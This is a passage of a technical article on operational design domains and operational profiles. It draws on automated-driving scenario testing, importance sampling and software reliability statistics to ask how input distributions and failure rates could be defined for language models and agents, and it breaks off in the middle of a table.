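# Defining an operational input distribution for general-purpose language models

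## What is an operational design domain, and why does it need frequencies?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a system may handle a dry motorway but not a snowy village street, so its manufacturer has to state where and when it may drive. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic and the road. One example in the standard is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts by day along one prescribed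 route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

The domain sets the boundary within which the system drives. When conditions fall outside it, for instance because lane markings the system needs have worn away, the system either asks a person to take over or, if it is more highly automated, brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In practice, manufacturers define this boundary loosely. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum read the published descriptions of ten commercial systems from General Motors, Tesla and comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance software, and found mostly lists of exclusions in everyday language. General Motors excludes rain, comma.ai excludes heavy rain, and Tesla excludes heavy rain for most of its features and rain for one of them, but the descriptions do not define when rain counts as heavy.

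Even a sharper boundary would not specify how often each condition inside it occurs. Hildebrandt and colleagues also collected road images on which successive versions of comma.ai's software disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, which they took as a sign that at least one version had failed. In samples of 250 such images from each of the company's two datasets, 31% and 26% of the images were inside the software's stated domain. So the software can fail where its makers intended it to work, and a driver can't tell from the list of exclusions how often to expect this. Similarly, two military bases could fit the same description, but if one had an empty perimeter road and the other had recruits crossing on foot all day, the same vehicle would be much more dangerous on the second.

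Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%; a second reverses the proportions and measures 86%. Both calculations are correct and both test sets are within the domain, pictures of dogs and cats, but the results differ because the proportions do. With cats and dogs in the ratio in which they occur in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock proposes keeping the description of the domain and adding the probability that each class of situation within it occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, likewise holds that assessing an autonomous vehicle requires probabilities within the domain, not just a list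 of possible scenarios.

### The operational profile

An operational profile supplies the frequencies that an operational design domain lacks. It is the probability distribution over the demands and conditions that a system meets in use, and software engineers had a name for it well before self-driving cars existed. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, introduced the idea with two co-authors in a 1987 book. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, recalls that the purpose was to let testers make their tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect that realism. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, turned the idea into a procedure for development teams and described the profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used".

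Such a profile can be a simple list of operations with a probability for each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for practitioners, Musa describes one for a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Its operations include entering a phone number, processing a fax call, and auditing part of the number database. The team had 500 test cases to distribute and gave 17% of them, or 85, to fax calls. Musa did not think the probabilities were hard to obtain. Teams can often get them from an earlier release or a similar product, and for a new product somebody has usually had to estimate them already to argue that it would make money.

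In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) warn that a wrong profile can in theory push the estimated reliability to any value between 0 and 1. Some engineers held that the errors likely in practice do little damage, but Strigini and Littlewood thought the profession had too little experience to know in advance which approximations would be acceptable.

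Reliability engineers call one unit of use a demand. It may be a phone call, a signal to the shutdown system of a power station or, for a language model, a single request or a whole conversation (the choice of unit turns out to matter a good deal). Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of demand *x* under the profile, and let *F*(*x*) equal 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is the probability that a demand drawn from the profile ends in failure:

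failure rate = Σ *P*(*x*) · *F*(*x*), summed over all demands *x*

Zhao gives a sum of this form for the simplest case, in which the program always responds to the same demand in the same way and a judge recognises every failure. If the program's responses vary at random, *F*(*x*) becomes the probability of failure on *x*. In both cases, *F* depends on the program and on what we decide to call a failure, while *P* depends on the people who use the program.

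Suppose an invoicing program's only fault is that it rounds foreign-currency amounts incorrectly. A neighbourhood shop and an exporter use the program, and each makes only three kinds of demand on it.

| Demand *x* | *F*(*x*) | *P*(*x*) for the shop | *P*(*x*) for the exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice in the home currency | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Refund in the home currency | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Invoice in a foreign currency | 1 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

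The shop's failure rate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%, and the exporter's is 60%. Both firms run the same code with the same fault, and the program was meant to handle every demand in the table. The rates differ because the two firms make those demands with different frequencies. Strigini and Littlewood mention operating systems as a real example, since their profiles differ dramatically between users, and so does the reliability each user experiences.

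Most programs accept far more than three demands, but a tester who has the profile does not need to know *F* for every one. The tester can draw demands at random with the probabilities in the profile, run them and count the failures. If the draws are independent, the program does not change during testing and the tester judges the outcomes correctly, the proportion of failures estimates the failure rate, and a standard binomial interval expresses the uncertainty. A thousand demands drawn from the shop's profile would produce about ten failures.

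### Two purposes of testing

In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which assesses how reliable the program already is. Testers often do debug testing, in which they try extreme values, odd combinations and inputs that broke the last version. Debug methods therefore tend not to use random selection from an operational profile, whereas operational testing depends on it entirely. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the learner does badly, and operational testing to the driving examination.

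The proportion of debug tests that fail depends on which cases the tester chose, so it can't be read as the failure rate in use. Suppose a tester suspects the currency code in the invoicing program and aims 80 of 100 test cases at it, and only those 80 fail. The resulting 80% failure rate reflects the tester's selection, and neither the shop nor the exporter will experience it. A colleague with other suspicions would have obtained a different number from the same program. The tests provide information about *F* but none about *P*. Importance sampling can correct for the selection by weighting each result by how often the demand occurs in use relative to how often the tests included it, but the tester needs the operational profile to calculate those weights.

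Counting faults instead of failures does not help, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In field data on large IBM software products that E. N. Adams published in 1984, about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year for a user, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Repairing many bugs may therefore barely improve reliability, and a program with many unrepaired bugs may hardly ever fail.

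Defenders of debug testing have long objected that drawing tests at random from a profile is a slow way to find bugs. Strigini and Littlewood accept that this may be true for some kinds of software, but they cite evidence that random testing can be quite efficient. In their view, its particular advantage is that it tends to find faults in proportion to the failures they cause. This makes it useful for improving everyday reliability but a poor safeguard against a rare and disastrous fault, which a tester would much rather look for deliberately.

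### What a language model receives

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in many products images as well, and produces text in response. When someone types a question to a chat assistant built on such a model, the model receives that question along with the conversation so far and system instructions, which the company running the service has written and the user normally does not see. It may also receive documents that the user attached or a search fetched, and results from tools such as a calculator or a database. The model processes all of this as one input, and a change in any part can change the reply.

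One can imagine writing down the profile for a narrow service. Zhao's running example is a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions from an account summary and the company's policy documents, and cannot alter the account. Zhao suggests sorting its demands by the kind of billing question, the language, the customer's circumstances and the documents retrieved, and estimating the common frequencies from the service's own records. Rare demands would have to be collected separately. This is laborious, but it is much the same job that Musa's team did for forwarded phone calls.

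An input distribution is harder to define for an agent, a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. When a user wants a bug fixed, the agent opens files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, and each result becomes part of the input to the next step. Much of an agent's input therefore results from what it has just done. This is also true to some extent of aircraft control software, whose successive sensor readings depend on one another, and Strigini and Littlewood advise that testers will often have to treat a long stretch of readings as a single input. But engineers can simulate the well-understood physics of an aircraft, and there is no comparable theory of the web pages and files that an agent will come across.

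The makers of general-purpose models do not fix the uses in advance. One model may draft a letter, explain a blood test, translate a contract and write software for different people, and this breadth is much of what its maker is selling. Other companies then build products on the model, with their own system instructions and for purposes its maker may not have thought of. Users also find new uses. Strigini and Littlewood remarked of 1990s business software that having a product in operation stimulates people to "creative operations that were not envisaged by its designers", so its designers could predict its use only imperfectly. Users have far more room to invent such operations with a program that accepts any text.

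Yet frequencies matter here as they did for the two firms and their invoices. In one evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer about 13% of them wrong, or about 41% if the proportions were reversed. Both mixes are invented, and Zhao points out that the mixes in the evaluation were too.

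A language model's operational profile is the distribution of all the inputs it receives. Data that could help estimate this distribution already exist. Companies store records of real conversations and agent sessions, surveys can establish who the users are, and researchers have compiled lists of the tasks people do. Can any of these sources supply the input frequencies for a chat assistant or an agent, and would failure rates calculated from them match the rates at which users later encounter failures? If no such distribution can be obtained, what does a tester learn by searching for failures and finding one?

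## How does automated driving build and use a distribution of scenarios?

Testers of automated vehicles estimate how often scenarios occur from recorded traffic, one type of manoeuvre at a time. In a cut-in, for example, a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead of the automated vehicle. If the gap is short and the car is slow, the automated vehicle must brake hard to avoid hitting it. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used recordings from Ann Arbor, Michigan, to estimate how often a simulated automated vehicle would crash when another car cuts in.

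### From conditions to a density

Before fitting a distribution, someone has to decide which quantities it will cover. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists parameters such as speed with their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For instance, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for road vehicles, with headings for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The car that cuts in is a dynamic element, but a tester needs more than a taxonomy that permits other cars to change lanes to know what to simulate.

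*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is written in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value so that a simulator can run it.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
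|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car in the next lane moves in ahead of the automated vehicle |
| Logical | Speed of the other car: 2 to 40 metres per second; gap: 0.1 to 75 metres; time to collision: more than 0 seconds |
| Concrete | Speed: 20 metres per second; gap: 15 metres; time to collision: 3 seconds |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so the automated vehicle in the concrete scenario is travelling at 25 metres per second. The speed and gap ranges are the ones Zhao and colleagues used to select their recordings.

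In Menzel and colleagues' definition of a logical scenario, probability distributions and correlations are optional. A manufacturer can therefore turn a verbal description into executable tests without knowing how often each situation occurs. The parameter ranges may come from a regulation. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

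Zhao and colleagues did add distributions, using data from 98 cars whose sensors measured the distance to the vehicle ahead. Of the 403,581 lane changes recorded, they kept the roughly 174,000 in which the recording car was closing on the car that had moved in. They sampled the other car's speed directly from the recorded values, which have one peak for local roads and another for highways. They fitted curves to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so that the dangerous cases (small gaps, short times) became large values in the distribution's thin upper tail. They used a Pareto distribution for the reciprocal of the gap and an exponential distribution, with a mean that falls as speed rises, for the reciprocal of the time to collision. To generate a cut-in, the program draws a speed and a gap, draws a time to collision from the curve for that speed, and calculates how fast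 the automated vehicle must be going.

The recordings contained one such cut-in for every 7.64 miles of driving. Dividing the probability of a crash per cut-in by this distance gives a crash rate per mile, though only for crashes of this type.

### Estimating the crash rate

Let *x* stand for one cut-in, described by its three parameters, and let *p*(*x*) be the fitted density. As before, *F*(*x*) is 1 for a failure, here a crash, and 0 otherwise. Because the parameters are continuous, the sum that defined the failure rate becomes an integral:

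γ = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

As with the invoices, a tester can estimate γ by plain sampling, simulating *n* cut-ins drawn from *p* and counting the crashes. The standard error of the estimate is √(γ(1 − γ)/*n*), or √((1 − γ)/(γ*n*)) as a fraction of γ. If γ is one in a million and we want a standard error of 10% of γ, *n* has to be about 100 million, and about 100 of those runs will be crashes. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% would take nearly four times as many runs.

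Almost all of this computing time goes on cut-ins that the vehicle handles easily. Importance sampling saves much of it by drawing cut-ins from a proposal distribution *q*, in which dangerous ones are more common, and correcting for this afterwards. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the integral unchanged:

γ = ∫ *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *F*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *q*(*x*) d*x*

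The right-hand side is the average of *F*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) when *x* comes from *q*. So the tester draws cut-ins from *q* and weights each crash by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). This works only if *q* gives some probability to every cut-in that can occur and would cause a crash.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and a tester makes 500 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins very tight. Each crash in a very tight cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. If 50 of the very tight cut-ins end in a crash and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. But a crash in an ordinary cut-in counts as about 2 crashes, so a single one would raise the estimate about 200-fold. The estimate can therefore be very unstable if the tester guesses wrongly about which cut-ins lead to crashes.

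The ideal *q* would contain only cut-ins that end in a crash, in the proportions in which they occur. One run would then give γ exactly, but the tester would already have to know γ to construct this *q*. Zhao and colleagues approximated it by simulating a batch of cut-ins, shifting *q* towards those that ended in a crash, and repeating this several times.

They then compared the two methods, stopping each when an 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate. For crashes, plain sampling needed the equivalent of 47.1 million miles of driving and importance sampling needed 4,020 miles. Importance sampling accounts for only part of this nearly 12,000-fold difference, because the larger figure includes 7.64 miles of driving for each cut-in and the smaller one includes only the few seconds of the cut-in itself. Zhao and colleagues also compared the methods on what they call conflicts,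 in which the automated vehicle comes too close to the other car. There the ratio of miles was about 2,800, but the number of simulations fell from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The reduction in simulations should be larger for crashes, since the method helps most with rare events.

The two methods also converged on the same conflict rate, which is a good check on the reweighting. But both used the same *p* and simulated the same car, so their agreement is not evidence that *p* or the car was realistic. Zhao and colleagues based the car's emergency braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60 and cautioned that their approximation might not represent production systems well.

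### Finding the most probable crash

An engineer who has to improve the vehicle may want an example of a likely crash more than an estimate of the crash rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes finding the most likely failure from falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail. Falsification doesn't require a probability model, but finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate both do.

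Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat a scenario as a sequence of short steps. In a cut-in, *sₜ* could be the positions and speeds of both cars at step *t*, and *xₜ* what the other driver does next, such as steering or braking. The aim is to choose the whole sequence of *x* values so as to

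maximise Π *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), on condition that the last state is a failure.

A reinforcement-learning program controls the other car and learns by trial and error to get a high score. Each move adds the logarithm of that move's probability to the score. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the cars crashed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable crash gets the highest score.

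Without *p*, the search would find failures too easily. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings some failure can almost always be reached, since an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for anyone to avoid it. A program free to do anything could also make another car move into our lane half a metre ahead and stop abruptly. An engineer would learn little from such a crash. The probability model penalizes these moves and steers the search towards things that drivers do.

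Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and told its developers about the near mid-air collisions they found. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that, even with a probability model, the search in practice tends to find crashes that no vehicle could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They got more variety by adding knowledge about driving to the score.

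A tester also can't infer the failure rate from the most probable failure alone. If the most likely sequence leading to a crash has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other sequences each have a probability of one in 100 million, the others are together a hundred times as likely as the one the search returns. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes a related criticism of falsification methods in general, which tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

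### Unclear boundaries and uncertain tails

All of these methods take *p* as given, but there are several reasons to doubt it. One is that a tester fitting a density for a particular domain must first decide which recordings belong to that domain, which is hard because manufacturers publish only loose descriptions. Hildebrandt and colleagues checked 500 images from each of comma.ai's two datasets and judged 46% and 42% to be outside the domain of the company's own software. These figures overstate the problem, because half of each sample was chosen from images on which the software seemed to have failed. But even among images on which successive versions of the software agreed, 24% and 11% were outside. Read literally, the domain description included an image of a hiking trail, and the researchers had to meet and write extra rules before they could agree on the labels.

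Even when the boundary is clear and the tester has thousands of recorded cut-ins, few of them are as extreme as the ones where crashes happen. In that range, the fitted density depends heavily on the fitting method. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) fitted two densities to the same 2,916 cut-ins from German motorways. Kernel density estimation puts a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and averages the curves. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to reshape one standard bell curve until it matches the data. They then used importance sampling to simulate the same driver model with cut-ins from each density. The estimated crash probability was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the normalizing flow.

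It is hard to say which estimate is better, because the researchers had no true crash rate to compare them with. The normalizing flow gave a better fit to cut-ins held back from the fitting when these included ordinary ones. On extreme cut-ins alone, kernel density estimation did better when the researchers used 40% of the data or less, and about equally well when they used more. More simulation would not settle the question. When they repeated the kernel estimate 50 times on the full data, the results hardly varied, yet they were some 40 times higher than the normalizing flow's. A confidence interval that reflects only the number of simulated runs can therefore be narrow and far from the truth.

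Zhao and colleagues had to choose between an exponential and a Pareto distribution for the reciprocal of the time to collision. The two fitted almost equally well, with a difference of 0.23% in the statistical criterion they used, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. But a Pareto distribution can have a much heavier tail, and in their simulations the time to collision had more influence on crashes than the gap did. They did not report what the crash rate would have been with the Pareto distribution.

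### Dependencies between conditions

The parameters of a cut-in may also depend on one another. If 1% of cut-ins have a dangerously short gap and 1% have a dangerously short time to collision, one cut-in in 10,000 has both when the two are independent, and one in 100 does when they always coincide. Zhao and colleagues treated gap and time to collision as independent at any given speed, because the distribution of times to collision looked much the same for short and long gaps. That assumption is reasonable for most of the data, but comparing whole distributions is a weak test of whether it holds for the rare combinations that cause crashes.

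Testers can avoid the assumption by fitting all the parameters jointly, as de Gelder and colleagues did with four. The data needed rises steeply with each added parameter, so testers who do this usually use few parameters and leave out things like rain, road curvature and vehicle type.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to include many more conditions without recording every combination. The modeller divides each condition into classes and looks up how often each class occurs by itself, for instance in weather statistics, then writes simple rules for how the conditions depend on each other and specifies how strictly each rule holds. For the cut-in, one rule might be that drivers leave longer gaps in heavier rain. An algorithm searches for a joint distribution that keeps the known frequencies of rain and of gaps and follows the rule as closely as those frequencies allow. It can then add some random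 variation. The result is a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which a program can draw the conditions one after another.

This takes much less work than filling in a table of every combination, but many joint distributions fit the same separate frequencies, and the rule that selects one may be only the modeller's opinion. Wiesbrock suggests checking the rules against data where data exist. Another difficulty is that the program turns a class such as "short gap" into a number by drawing evenly from its interval. If the class runs from 0 to 10 metres, a gap of 1 metre is as likely as one of 9. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources.

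The worked example is a railway line with weather, signals, a train and two roads that cross the track. For simplicity, Wiesbrock gives many of its quantities uniform distributions, and the model does not account for drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing. A research project has used a rudimentary version to produce prototype tests for an object-detection system. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments with a simple example, even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions without regard to how often they occur. The new method has yet to be tried in depth on a concrete AI system or compared with conventional testing.

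### Situations missing from the records

A density fitted to cut-ins covers only the kinds of cut-in that its parameters can describe. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, the other car keeps a constant speed once it has changed lanes. The model therefore sets *p* to zero for a driver who cuts in and then brakes for an animal, and importance sampling cannot recover that case. Zhao and colleagues also left out the 57% of recorded lane changes in which the cars were not closing on each other, some of which would become dangerous if the driver in front braked. The recordings show how people in one American city drove around other human drivers, and people may drive differently around a cautious automated vehicle.

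Christensen and colleagues examined how to derive the domain itself from records. Their method assigns each recorded condition a bell-shaped function and combines these into a score between 0 and 1, which is high near the records and falls with distance from them. Conditions that score above a threshold belong to the domain. The method merges repeated observations first, so a condition that occurred a thousand times affects the score no more than one that occurred once. The resulting boundary therefore leaves out the frequencies in the original data.

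They tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domains they already knew, using about 622,000 recorded states for one and 386,000 for the other. They set the threshold so that the method would reject about 10% of valid new records. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the first component and 46% for the second, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10% target applies to new points that resemble the records, whereas half of the test points were spread evenly across the parameter ranges, including regions the aircraft seldom or never entered.

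A safety engineer may accept wrongly excluding valid conditions, since the system will then hand over control too often rather than too rarely. The exclusion is a more serious problem for anyone estimating a failure rate, because conditions missing from the records contribute nothing to the estimate. Christensen and colleagues note that the domain can also wrongly include unsafe conditions, since any that appear in the records stay inside it. They have not tested how well the boundary holds when operating conditions drift away from the recorded ones.

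## What counts as one input to a language model?

In the driving studies, the unit was one cut-in. Testers knew how often cut-ins happen, so they could convert a crash rate per cut-in into a rate per mile. A chat assistant has no obvious unit. A tester could count single replies, whole conversations, tasks, or everything one person does with the assistant in a month, and each choice can give a different failure rate for the same model and users.

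Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 contains a serious error and every conversation has 20 replies. If errors are independent, about 2% of conversations contain at least one serious error (1 − 0.999²⁰).

| Unit | Replies | Units with an error, if errors are independent | Units with an error, if one user in 1,000 gets nothing but errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Conversation | 20 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
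| Task | 60 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| User-month | 600 | 45% | 0.1% |

The error rate per reply is the same in both columns, so we can't tell from it whether nearly half the users will see an error this month or almost none will. We also need to know how errors cluster.

The unit can even change which model looks best. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models for code and counted references to software packages that do not exist, which an attacker could register and fill with malware. GPT-5.4-mini invented 5.02% of the package names it mentioned, the highest share of the five, but only 2.15% of its replies contained an invented name, the lowest share. This is mainly because it declined, or returned no usable code, on 31.5% of the prompts. Such replies mention no packages, so they lower the rate per reply without changing the rate per mention.

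A published failure rate sometimes applies to only one unit, such as the prompt. Kaur (2026) discusses an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Anthropic tested Claude 2, one of its early models, by sampling five responses to each of 328 prompts, and reported that the model had produced something worse than a standard refusal on four prompts, or 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that the report doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad.

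A task is often the unit that users care about. An assistant may make a mistake and correct it two replies later, or give 20 accurate replies without solving the problem. But a task is also the hardest unit to define. For a billing dispute, Zhao suggests that the unit should start with a new request and end with an adequate answer, a referral to a person, the customer giving up, or a limit on the number of turns. The tester has to decide in advance how to score each ending and what the assistant may remember from one task to the next.

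The unit also determines how much long conversations count. If one conversation in ten has 41 replies and the rest have one each, the long ones make up 10% of conversations but 82% of replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled by both units. They drew user messages at random from OpenAI's records, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. They also drew conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and took the last reply of each.

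### How much information dependent replies carry

A tester who wants the rate per reply may still collect whole conversations, since companies store replies that way. Replies in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so their outcomes tend to be alike. If the tester samples conversations of equal length at random, this similarity does not bias the average, but it makes the average less certain than one from the same number of independent replies.

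Let σ² be the variance of one outcome, *m* the number of replies in each conversation, and *r* the correlation between the outcomes of two replies from the same conversation. The number of failures in a conversation has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ². With independent replies it would be *m*σ². The ratio of the two is the design effect, and dividing the number of replies *n* by it gives the effective sample size:

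design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Suppose a sample has 2,000 replies, 20 from each of 100 conversations, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the sample is as informative as about 190 independent replies. If 5% of the replies fail, the 95% interval is plus or minus 3 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the replies were independent. Longer conversations would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5, or 200. Taking one reply from each of 2,000 conversations would give a much more precise estimate.

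The 0.5 correlation is invented, but some tests have higher correlations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. The average correlation within a rule was 0.90 across 30 models, so the whole set of questions was equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% correctly, this widens the interval from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5. Repeating a query can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

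There is less evidence about real conversations. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions without clearing the conversation between questions. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a session moves at random between unobserved states with different success rates. For Claude's reading questions they found three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and a session tended to stay in the same state from one question to the next. This model gave a wider interval for Claude's reliability than a model that assumes independence.

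This is weak evidence that earlier questions affected later ones. The held-out outcomes were only about 1.2 times as probable under the three-state model as under a one-state model, and the one-state model predicted best in two of the four sessions. When the researchers shuffled Claude's reading outcomes, which removes any effect of order, the three-state interval was slightly wider than it was for the original order (0.228 against 0.218). Much of the width therefore seems to come from the extra states. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that their artificial sessions are not direct evidence of how context builds up in real use.

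A tester with real conversations can avoid guessing *r*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the observed scores to measure how much outcomes in the same group vary together. These can fail with small samples. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

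Conversations may also depend on one another because they share a user, an outage or an outdated document that the service keeps retrieving. When a human tester tries a hundred attacks on a model, adapting each to the model's last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and the tester would have to start over to produce another independent one.

### One request, many wordings

Even a single request can reach the model in many forms. Zhao therefore describes use in two layers. The first is the operational profile *P*ᵤ(*d*) of a user population *u*, where a demand *d* might be asking why a bill went up. The second is a conditional distribution *K*ᵤ(*w* | *d*), which gives the probability that a user expresses this demand as the concrete input *w*, with a particular wording, layout and language. If *F*(*w*) is the probability that the model fails on that input, then

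failure rate = Σ *P*ᵤ(*d*) Σ *K*ᵤ(*w* | *d*) · *F*(*w*), summed over demands *d* and their wordings *w*

Conventional software can make the second layer unnecessary. For example, a calculator that ignores spaces gives the same result for "17+25" and "17 + 25". A language model, however, may respond differently when the same request is worded differently. Suppose 70% of customers ask about their bill in a full sentence, and the assistant fails on 1% of these questions. The other 30% type a fragment, and it fails on 20% of those. The overall failure rate is 6.7%, but a tester who tries only full sentences will measure 1%.

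Testers have some choice in where to draw the line between a demand and its wording. Defining demands narrowly leaves less variation within each one, but testers then have more frequencies to estimate and fewer records for each. Zhao adds that testers must not count variation in the second layer if they have already counted it in the profile.

Changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can change a model's measured accuracy. Zhao cites a 2024 figure from Sclar and colleagues, who found differences of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a model now long out of date. Some differences of this kind come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2, a small Google model, with 12 prompt templates. When they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation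 of 28 points. The standard deviation was only half a point when another model judged its written answers.

An average can stay stable while many individual answers change, though. Hua and colleagues also had people check samples of answers from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, and on 27% of the questions the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves for 13 models. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but in the worst case, a very small model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to 47% of school mathematics problems.

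Even a few percentage points of accuracy can matter when estimating failure rates. On those mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% averaged over all wordings, so its error rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. All 13 models did worse on average with the paraphrases. The problems have been public for years, so the models may have seen the original wording in training. If they did, scores on the paraphrases are probably a better guide to how the models perform in actual use.

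Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and odd spacing lowered the scores of even the largest models by several points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as models with public weights. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the correct result in 37 to 38% of cases with each of four prompt formats. The best format for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between a run with 50 cases and one with 100, but this may have been chance.

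The researchers chose the wordings in all these studies, so the results do not show how many users write in each way, which is what *K*ᵤ describes.

### Inputs that depend on the model

To see how the model's own replies affect what it receives later, let *w*₁ be the first complete input, *yₜ* the model's reply at turn *t*, and *hₜ* everything in the conversation up to that reply. Now let *u* stand for an individual user. The probability of a whole conversation is then

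*P*(*u*) · *P*(*d* | *u*) · *K*ᵤ(*w*₁ | *d*) · Π *M*(*yₜ* | *hₜ*) · *Q*(*wₜ₊₁* | *hₜ*, *yₜ*, *u*, *d*)

where the product runs over the turns. *M* is the model, and *Q* describes what comes back after each reply, including the possibility that the user leaves. For an agent, what comes back is often a tool result, which a tester may have to simulate.

| Factor | What it describes | What a tester can observe |
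|---|---|---|
| *P*(*u*) | How much of the use comes from each user | The company can count this from its accounts; outsiders usually can't |
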